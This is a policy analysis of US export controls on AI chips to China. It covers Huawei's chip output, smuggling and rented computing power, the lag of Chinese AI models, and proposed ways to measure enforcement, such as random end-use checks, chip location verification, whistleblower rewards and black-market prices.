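Huawei's Ascend chips dominate China's domestic supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million far more powerful chips. Huawei's output would therefore provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. IFP's estimate, as cited by David Feith for the Hudson Institute, is lower, at 1 to 2 percent of American output.

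Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, because Chinese companies are only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch calculated Huawei's production from the amount of memory Huawei could get. The last column below converts the chips to H100 equivalents, counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100 (Epoch's figure) and each 910C as about three-quarters of one (ChinaTalk's figure).

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
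|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled by 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of this year's "domestic" computing power therefore depends on foreign memory. Chinese firms legally bought over ten million HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and smugglers brought in more afterwards. A teardown of the 910C also found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Counts of Chinese production thus include some hardware obtained in violation of the export rules.

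Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's projected output. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach about 11 percent. Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, far more than the 2028 figure, though Nvidia's output will presumably have grown as well.

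The other limit is chip manufacturing. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch doesn't expect it to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. The Applied Materials fine was for ion implanters shipped to SMIC, but it came years after SMIC had received them, and the settlement did not bring them back.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's largest known data centre, a campus in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts for computing. Epoch estimated the power from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. It checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch's November article, as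 Xataka summarises it, puts the campus at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has the electricity, but a Chinese data centre would do only about 40 percent as much computing as an American one with the same power, because Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient.

Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a new campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, more than ten times what Horinger uses now. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake such ambitions for achievements.

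Chinese developers mostly use Ascend chips to run finished models and prefer Nvidia's for training new ones. Huawei said its whole line of large Ascend systems was ready to run DeepSeek's V4 within hours of the model's release, according to the South China Morning Post. But when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A Huawei-led team has since used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the later and smaller stage of training, on a DeepSeek model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*.

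Supply may be the bigger problem. According to a leaked transcript reported in Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

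Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many, since it has cheap energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes only about a million chips suited to AI in a year, split among rival companies. Huawei does connect its chips in very large groups, with up to 8,192 in its newest system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch thinks this could narrow the gap in practice but finds too little evidence from real workloads to say how much.

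### More chips with fewer violations

The table below compares four scenarios for a year in which China starts with 4.6 million H100-equivalents, IFP's figure, and Huawei adds 880,000. All four hold rented capacity constant and ignore retirements.

| Scenario | Smuggled | Licensed | Total at year's end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling continues at the 2025 rate | 480,000 | 0 | 5.96 million | 30% |
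| Enforcement stops all smuggling | 0 | 0 | 5.48 million | 19% |
| Enforcement stops all smuggling, and Beijing admits the H200s from Hong Kong | 0 | 600,000 | 6.08 million | 32% |
| BIS licenses the chips that smugglers would have moved | 0 | 480,000 | 5.96 million | 30% |

In the third scenario, enforcement is perfect, but China ends up with more computing power than in the first. In the last, BIS legalizes the shipments that were being smuggled, so smuggling ends but the same number of chips reaches China. An agency that counted only violations would report the same success in the last three scenarios.

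With renting, by contrast, cases and fines could rise even while Chinese access falls. Chinese companies' use of more than a million H100-equivalents abroad was mostly legal until the November rule, but some of the same activity can now be a violation. Before the rule, IFP forecast that rented capacity would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and that the Chinese total would reach 8.8 million. Subtracting a year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would still leave 8.3 million, up 80 percent.

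BIS influences how much computing power China has more through licensing than through penalties. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented computing power without any smuggling.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

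Researchers usually measure the gap between the best Chinese and American models in months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. If a Chinese model released in October equals a score that an American model first reached in March, the lag is seven months. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on this measure since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the current lag at six and a half months.

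These are public release dates, which probably make the lag look too short. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag for this reason. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag could grow to nine months as rented chips became harder to get and American companies made their models harder to copy. The article also cites the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which gave a score of 65 to Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model, and 47 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese one. But the firm had just changed its method, and a difference in points does not translate directly into months.

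China's seven-month lag is short given how much less computing power it has. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent. ChinaTalk explains that IFP calculates this should give a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. IFP attributes the difference of six and a half months to adversarial distillation, in which developers send large numbers of questions to a rival's stronger model and train their own model on the answers. It based that on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

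These figures allow a rough estimate of how computing power affects the lag. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the lag, it adds a little over three months. Smuggled chips are about 14 percent of IFP's total for China. Removing all of them would raise the ratio by less than a quarter of a doubling and add about three weeks to the lag. Leading labs may hold more than their share of the smuggled chips, though. If a third of their computing power came from smugglers, losing it would set them back about two months. In either case, enforcement would have only a small effect on the lag.

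Distillation weakens the link further because it needs few chips. In February, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that it had traced 16 million exchanges to Chinese distillers, about 13 million of them to the lab MiniMax. In September, it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough. For example, when a model writes code on a customer's computer, the customer still sees every step it takes.

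Chinese labs have also found ways to use computing power more efficiently. In written testimony for a House committee hearing, Kyle Chan describes DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs to process text, and says that other Chinese labs have adopted it. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, presents such innovations as a response to the restrictions. But most of these methods are public, so American labs, which have far more chips, can use them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* distinguishes three ways for a lab with little computing power to gain efficiency: finding new methods faster than its rivals, copying theirs, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first could put it ahead, and according to ChinaTalk, there is little reason to expect labs that can run fewer experiments to discover more.

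The lag is also a poor measure of how many people can use a model. When Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, released its K2 model in 2025, users complained that it was slow, and the company acknowledged it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that the chip shortage hurt most when companies ran models for users, and that releasing models openly let foreign companies with better hardware run them instead. A country could therefore stay seven months behind on tests but be much further behind in how much work its AI does.

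### Estimating what would have happened without controls

Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI depends on how it would have developed without them, which nobody can observe. Comparing China before and after the October 2022 controls doesn't isolate their effect, because ChatGPT appeared the following month, demand for AI chips surged everywhere, and Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry. Huawei nearly doubled its output of Ascend chips between 2025 and 2026, but the AI boom would have caused part of that increase even without the controls.

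One way to estimate a control's effect is to model what would happen with and without it. ChinaTalk did this for the November rental rule, estimating how much computing power Chinese firms would have in clusters of more than 2,000 chips in each case, and how much later they would reach a given level under the rule. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to the rule stopping a bit more than half of rented computing power.

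The largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half of the spread in its results. The exemption for recommendation systems could cover a lot, since the company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The months in the model's results are also months of computing power, not capability. At the exchange rate above, Chinese labs that lost half of their rented chips, or a sixth of what they can use for frontier training, would fall behind by less than one extra month in capability.

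Sudden changes in access offer more direct evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. The timing fits, but one company's delay may have other causes. The rental rule also came in the same autumn as the American measures against distillation, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which caused it. DeepSeek's R2 is better evidence that the kind of chip matters, since the company tried both kinds for the same model. It doesn't show how much delay DeepSeek would have avoided if it could have bought any chip it wanted.

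Earlier, in June 2025, RAND's *Full Stack* had concluded that the controls were limiting Chinese developers' computing power and forcing them to choose between better models now and less dependence on foreign suppliers later. It examined Chinese industrial policy, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. RAND also noted that the Chinese government's own programmes allocate chips inefficiently, so the controls may not be the cause of every shortage.

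The effect on American suppliers is easier to see. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge over the H20 restrictions of April 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In one quarter of 2025 its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, but its revenue from data centre processors was 50 percent higher than a year before, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia's loss from the controls was probably smaller than the missing Chinese revenue, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make, and it could use some of the same manufacturing capacity to supply them.

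### Bought time or hastened self-reliance

Supporters of the controls say they bought time, and their best evidence is how far Huawei lags. Huawei's newest chip has half the arithmetic power of an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the company has to ration memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, and the controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory account for much of that gap. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the loopholes and stop distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it would gain from such a policy.

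Others argue that the controls pushed China to build what it would otherwise have bought. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), on a Chinese city government's website, says that they "accelerated China's push to build a self-sufficient AI stack". A Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the restrictions, and Huang has long argued that excluding American companies helps their Chinese competitors. These sources have interests too, but the mechanism is plausible. Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to put up with Huawei's immature software. Now many have to, and the problems they report help Huawei improve it. Epoch considers this feedback a realistic way for Huawei to catch up in software, but says the process is at an early stage. The market has also moved toward domestic chips. The research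 firm TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models, notes that China had been producing chips for years before the AI boom. So some of China's progress since 2022 continues an older policy.

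Beijing's handling of the H200 is the most interesting evidence, and both sides can cite it. Those who believe China is self-reliant can say that it no longer needs the chips enough to let them in. Supporters of the controls can answer that Beijing is protecting Huawei from a better product and would do so with or without American restrictions. On that view, loosening the controls won't restore China's dependence on Nvidia, which would undercut the main argument for selling the chips. Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than Beijing allowed, which is relevant to whether China still needs them.

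The two accounts make different predictions for the next couple of years.

| What to watch | If controls mainly bought time | If controls mainly hastened self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output after the foreign HBM runs out | Stalls or falls in 2027 | Keeps rising on Chinese memory |
| Chips used to train the best Chinese models | Still Nvidia's, rented or smuggled | Increasingly Ascend |
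| Chinese companies free to choose | Buy Nvidia | Often buy Huawei |
| The lag after the rental rule | Grows | Changes little, or shrinks after a short delay |

So far, the evidence in the second and third rows supports the first account. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those labs can only rent or smuggle. Epoch also finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

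Both accounts could be right about different years. A memory shortage can limit Huawei to 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 while also financing the factories that end the shortage. On Epoch's optimistic assumptions, those factories would let Huawei make more than ten times as much in 2030 as in 2028.

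## Measurements that would test enforcement directly

Fines show what happened to exporters BIS has already caught. Testing whether enforcement keeps AI chips from reaching China requires evidence about the chips themselves, such as inspections, location signals, insider tips, black-market prices and customs records. Some of this evidence already exists, though most of it was collected for other purposes.

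### End-use checks

An end-use check is the most direct test, because an officer visits the declared buyer and looks for the goods. Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) choose which shipments to check. A supervisor then rates each check favourable, unfavourable if there are signs of diversion or misuse, or unverified if the officer could not complete it. The 1,840 checks of fiscal 2025 took place in 73 countries, but BIS did not say in its annual report how many buyers passed.

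The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives results for earlier years. It covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, of which supervisors rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS replied that almost 20 percent of the checks were not favourable and that this "demonstrates the effectiveness" of checking. The share was similar two decades earlier. GAO counted 428 checks after shipment on 7,680 licences for countries of concern between fiscal 2000 and 2002, and FreightWaves reports that 325 of them were favourable, so 24 percent were not.

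Neither percentage is a diversion rate, because specialists pick shipments that look suspicious. Suppose exporters make 1,000 shipments. Of the 100 that look suspicious, 20 end up in China, and of the 900 that look ordinary, 18 do. The true diversion rate is 3.8 percent, but specialists who check only the suspicious shipments report 20 percent. If they learn to pick out the 50 riskiest, of which 15 end up in China, the reported figure rises to 30 percent even though the true rate is still 3.8 percent.

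BIS's specialists chose shipments to check in different ways. Most of those the auditors interviewed did not know or use the agency's targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

Random checks would give a rate. If a share r of shipments goes astray and BIS inspects n of them at random, the chance that it finds no diversion at all is

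(1 − r)ⁿ

If the diversion rate were 1 percent, the chance that 300 random checks would find no diversions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if BIS ran 300 random checks and found none, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below about 1 percent. If it found three, the likely range would be 0.2 to 2.9 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent, BIS would need about 3,000 checks with no diversions, more than it does in a year.

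Random checks would also provide an estimate of the detection rate, which penalty totals cannot. Suppose 300 checks turned up 12 diversions and BIS already had open cases on three of them. Its estimated detection rate before the checks would be 25 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 57 percent.

The cost would be small. Officers stationed abroad made about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 of them. At that rate, 300 random checks would take a little over two officers a full year, or about $1.1 million at BIS's stated cost for its new enforcement posts. BIS would still have more than 1,500 checks to use on suspicious buyers.

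For AI hardware, BIS should sample individual chips at random rather than shipments, because one order can contain eight chips and another fifty thousand. An inspector would then look for each sampled chip by its serial number at a particular site. Chips at the same site tend to be diverted together, so checking 300 chips at three data centres would provide much less evidence than checking 300 chips at 300 sites.

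Buyers who refuse a check make the failure rate harder to measure. Among the Russia-related checks, the rate was 5.6 percent if every unverified buyer was honest and 19.5 percent if none was. GAO found in 2004 that China limited American officials' access to sites, which made it hard to verify anything there. A study using a random sample would have to count refusals separately and report the failure rate under both assumptions.

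BIS often tells the foreign government or the company that a check is coming, which makes deception easier. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used non-working replicas to prepare for an inspection. Inspectors also need technical knowledge, but in GAO's survey, three-quarters of the officials who had conducted checks said they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics. Of the companies GAO spoke to, 36 percent said nobody had asked whether they were meeting their licence conditions.

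More recent evidence on China is discouraging. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports. Most exports pose no risk or fall outside BIS's authority, so that ratio makes coverage look thinner than it was. The delays are more informative. Of the 642 checks, 99 remained open for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99, and BIS's managers did not know until the auditors told them. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the wording of the main finding because checks are only one part of its enforcement.

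In the Russia audit, the inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, in a reply signed by Kessler, on the grounds that an "arbitrary number" would push staff to rush checks "to meet a metric". He was right about that danger, and it applies equally to the penalty totals he offered Congress four months later.

### Location verification

A chip that reports its own position could replace many of these visits. TechSpot describes the usual proposal: the chip exchanges messages with a remote server over a secure channel, and the server estimates the distance from how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds,

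distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. An operator can slow a reply down but can't speed it up. A fast reply therefore proves that something is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a poor connection. The server also needs proof that the reply came from the right chip, which usually means a secret key built into the hardware.

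Nvidia already sells chips that can do part of this. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software collects operating data from each server and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

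Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of only Blackwell and newer chips, which leaves out the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. Nvidia also plans its own inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

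A smuggler will not install the location-reporting software, so the useful number is how many chips don't report. Suppose a manufacturer exports 500,000 chips and in a given month 460,000 report from approved places, 5,000 report from somewhere else and 35,000 don't report. The diversion rate is between 1 and 8 percent, depending on how many of the 35,000 were diverted and how many are unplugged or in storage. If inspectors looked for a random 300 of the 35,000 and could not find 60, about 7,000 would be missing. Adding the 5,000 that reported from somewhere else gives an estimate of 12,000 diverted chips, or 2.4 percent. Nobody outside Nvidia can do this calculation today, because Nvidia holds the data.

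Congress may change that with the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Tim Scott became the last key lawmaker to agree to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet voted on this year's.

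The act might not produce location data, because the House committee's text would let Commerce accept on-site audits instead of signals from the chips. ZDNet Korea reports that existing security practices could also count. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic", which gives a buyer time to move or replace equipment before each visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the quoted text and from the reasons for random checks. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

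Chipmakers first objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former chip designer, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's announcement has weakened the objection further, although tracking 100,000 chips of cooperative customers is easier than tracking millions.

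A more serious worry is that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to an American company, fearing that it could also spy on them or shut down on command. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this distrust as a threat to Nvidia's market share. The fear has some basis, since Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster also wanted to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. Later drafts dropped the idea. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft it examined barred features that would weaken cybersecurity and postponed broader data collection until after a study. Measuring a delay reveals little about what a customer is computing, but Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia other data, so it raises a stronger privacy concern than delay measurement alone.

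Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues for the act because "we have no idea where they go". Location verification would address that, but it can't show who is using a chip. A server in Johor would pass every location check even if a Chinese developer were renting it.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders can see things that neither an inspector nor a signal would reveal, such as a false purchase order. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations, and the bill went to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, BIS would have 60 days to open an investigation of a credible report, and employers could not punish staff for reporting. At the July hearing Representative Julie Johnson questioned Kessler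 about the current lack of whistleblower protections, according to the Office of Rep. Julie Johnson's *Johnson in Committee* (2026).

Rewards tied to fines would favour cases with large fines, as does the revenue argument for more agents. An informant in a case like that of Applied Materials could earn $25 million to $76 million, while one who exposed a smuggler with $1 million in reachable assets would get at most $300,000. Protection from retaliation may matter more than the money to the second informant. The reporting deadline would also add work for a staff that already has more leads than it can follow.

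Whistleblowers could encourage confessions too, because an employee with a large reward in mind raises the chance that a silent company gets caught.

The number of tips is a poor measure by itself, since it rises with publicity as well as with smuggling. But tips could provide the second net that Ormosi's method needs. Suppose BIS's own work uncovers 40 smuggling schemes in a year and tips point to 30, with six on both lists. BIS would have found a fifth of the schemes that informants know about, which suggests about 200 in all:

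40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The estimate assumes the two sources are independent. If large schemes attract both agents and informants, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total is higher than the estimate. BIS could do the calculation with almost no effort if it recorded where each case came from.

### Black-market prices

Chinese buyers pay smugglers partly for taking risks, so the price of a smuggled chip contains information about how risky smuggling is. A smuggler breaks even when the share of shipments he loses to seizure, s, equals his profit margin. If he sells chips at a premium k over what he paid, that share is

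s = k / (1 + k)

A premium k of 25 percent means smugglers expect to lose at most one shipment in five, and a premium of 100 percent means at most one in two. These are upper limits because the premium also covers shipping and middlemen and reflects the scarcity of the chips. If the premium stayed at 10 percent after a year of record fines, smugglers would evidently expect to lose no more than about 9 percent of their shipments.

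The price has to be read together with an estimate of volume:

| Black-market premium | Smuggled volume | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Smuggling has become harder |
| Rises | Rises | Demand has grown |
| Falls | Rises | Smuggling has become easier |
| Falls | Falls | Buyers have found other sources, such as licensed or Chinese chips |

Sellers in China advertise openly, so a few analysts could collect prices every week. The listings CNAS found show that this is possible, but also that some advertisements are fake. Test purchases would identify the fakes but cost far more. BIS's annual report contains no price series.

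### Customs records and the Russian precedent

Researchers have already tried several of these methods on the Western electronics in Russian weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off most exports of such parts. Early trade figures suggested that the controls were working. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that year that American exports to Russia in the controlled categories had fallen by over 90 percent, according to CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. The think tank Bruegel used data from 34 exporting countries and found that Russia's imports of computers, telecommunications equipment and microelectronics fell by 75 percent between December 2021 and April 2022.

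Goods soon began taking longer routes to Russia. Kellerman's *Chasing the Smugglers* cites a Financial Times analysis in which about $1 billion of dual-use goods left the European Union for Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia but never appeared in those countries' records. Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland studied trade in the goods that Russia's army most needed. In the first half of 2023, EU exports of these goods to the Caucasus and Central Asia were 145 percent higher than two years earlier, and those countries' exports of the same goods to Russia were up almost 1,500 percent.

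Comparing the two growth rates is more informative than either alone. EU exports to the region grew about two and a half times, which local demand might explain, while onward exports to Russia grew about sixteen times. But growth rates do not show how much of the lost trade came back. If the region had supplied 1 percent of Russia's needs before the war, a sixteenfold increase would bring it to 16 percent.

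Investigators have used weapons recovered in Ukraine as evidence that doesn't depend on customs records. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, took apart 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign components, of which at least 80 were subject to American export controls. This count does not show how many parts arrived. Parts in a Kalibr cruise missile appeared to date from 2018 and 2019, which would mean that someone obtained them after the first controls took effect in 2014. CSIS noted that Russia had probably acquired most of its American microelectronics before then.

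Simola also found that Russia was paying steep mark-ups for goods that came through third countries. At a 50 percent mark-up, a fixed budget buys a third fewer parts. Former State Department official Daniel Fried argues on this basis that leaky controls can still be worthwhile. Kellerman is sceptical, since Russia seems able to replace many of the lost goods through third countries and direct trade with China, and customs data miss any goods that smugglers hide completely.

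The same tests work less well for AI chips. Investigators cannot take apart a Chinese data centre as they did the missile, so they have to rely on procurement records and on serial numbers from seized or resold chips. Mark-ups may also matter less to a large Chinese AI company than to an army that needs millions of cheap parts. Customs records are the easiest of these tests to apply to AI hardware. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers uses the same logic, and analysts could repeat it every month for Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and other transit countries. A widening gap between two countries' figures would be a reason to inspect, though not proof of smuggling.

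BIS could do much of this itself with better tools. In 2022 CSIS found that BIS analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Excel, and the inspector general's Russia audit describes specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand. CSIS estimated that modern data systems would cost $25 million a year for five years, and that following up the extra leads they produced would require another $19.6 million a year for staff and secure offices. Together that is $44.6 million a year, less than a third of the nearly $152 million that Roll Call reports BIS wants for new agents and support specialists. BIS says work on automated tools is under way but depends on funding.

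### Deciding in advance what failure looks like

Kellerman observes that governments often fail to define what sanctions are for, which makes it hard to tell whether they work. Measurements of chip controls have the same problem if officials choose the favourable interpretation after seeing the result. For example, more seizures can mean better policing or more smuggling. For each step between a fine and China's AI development, the table therefore gives a result that would count as failure.

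| Question | Best measure within reach | What exists today | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does BIS catch violations? | Share of diversions found in random checks on which BIS already had a case | Targeted checks, with no published results for fiscal 2025 | The share stays low or falls while the penalty total rises |
| Do penalties deter violations? | Diversion rate in random checks from year to year, with black-market premiums as a cross-check | Occasional price reports and listings | The rate does not fall after large fines, or premiums shrink while smuggled volume grows |
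| Are fewer chips reaching China illegally? | Share of exported chips that neither report from an approved place nor turn up on inspection, compared with customs gaps | Nvidia's data on about 100,000 chips, and researchers' estimates of smuggling | Missing chips make up a growing share of exports, or customs gaps widen without another explanation |
| Do the controls slow China's AI? | Computing power that Chinese developers can use from all sources, compared with a forecast that assumes no controls | Estimates by ChinaTalk, Epoch AI and IFP, with wide ranges | The total keeps up with the forecast, even if smuggling has fallen |
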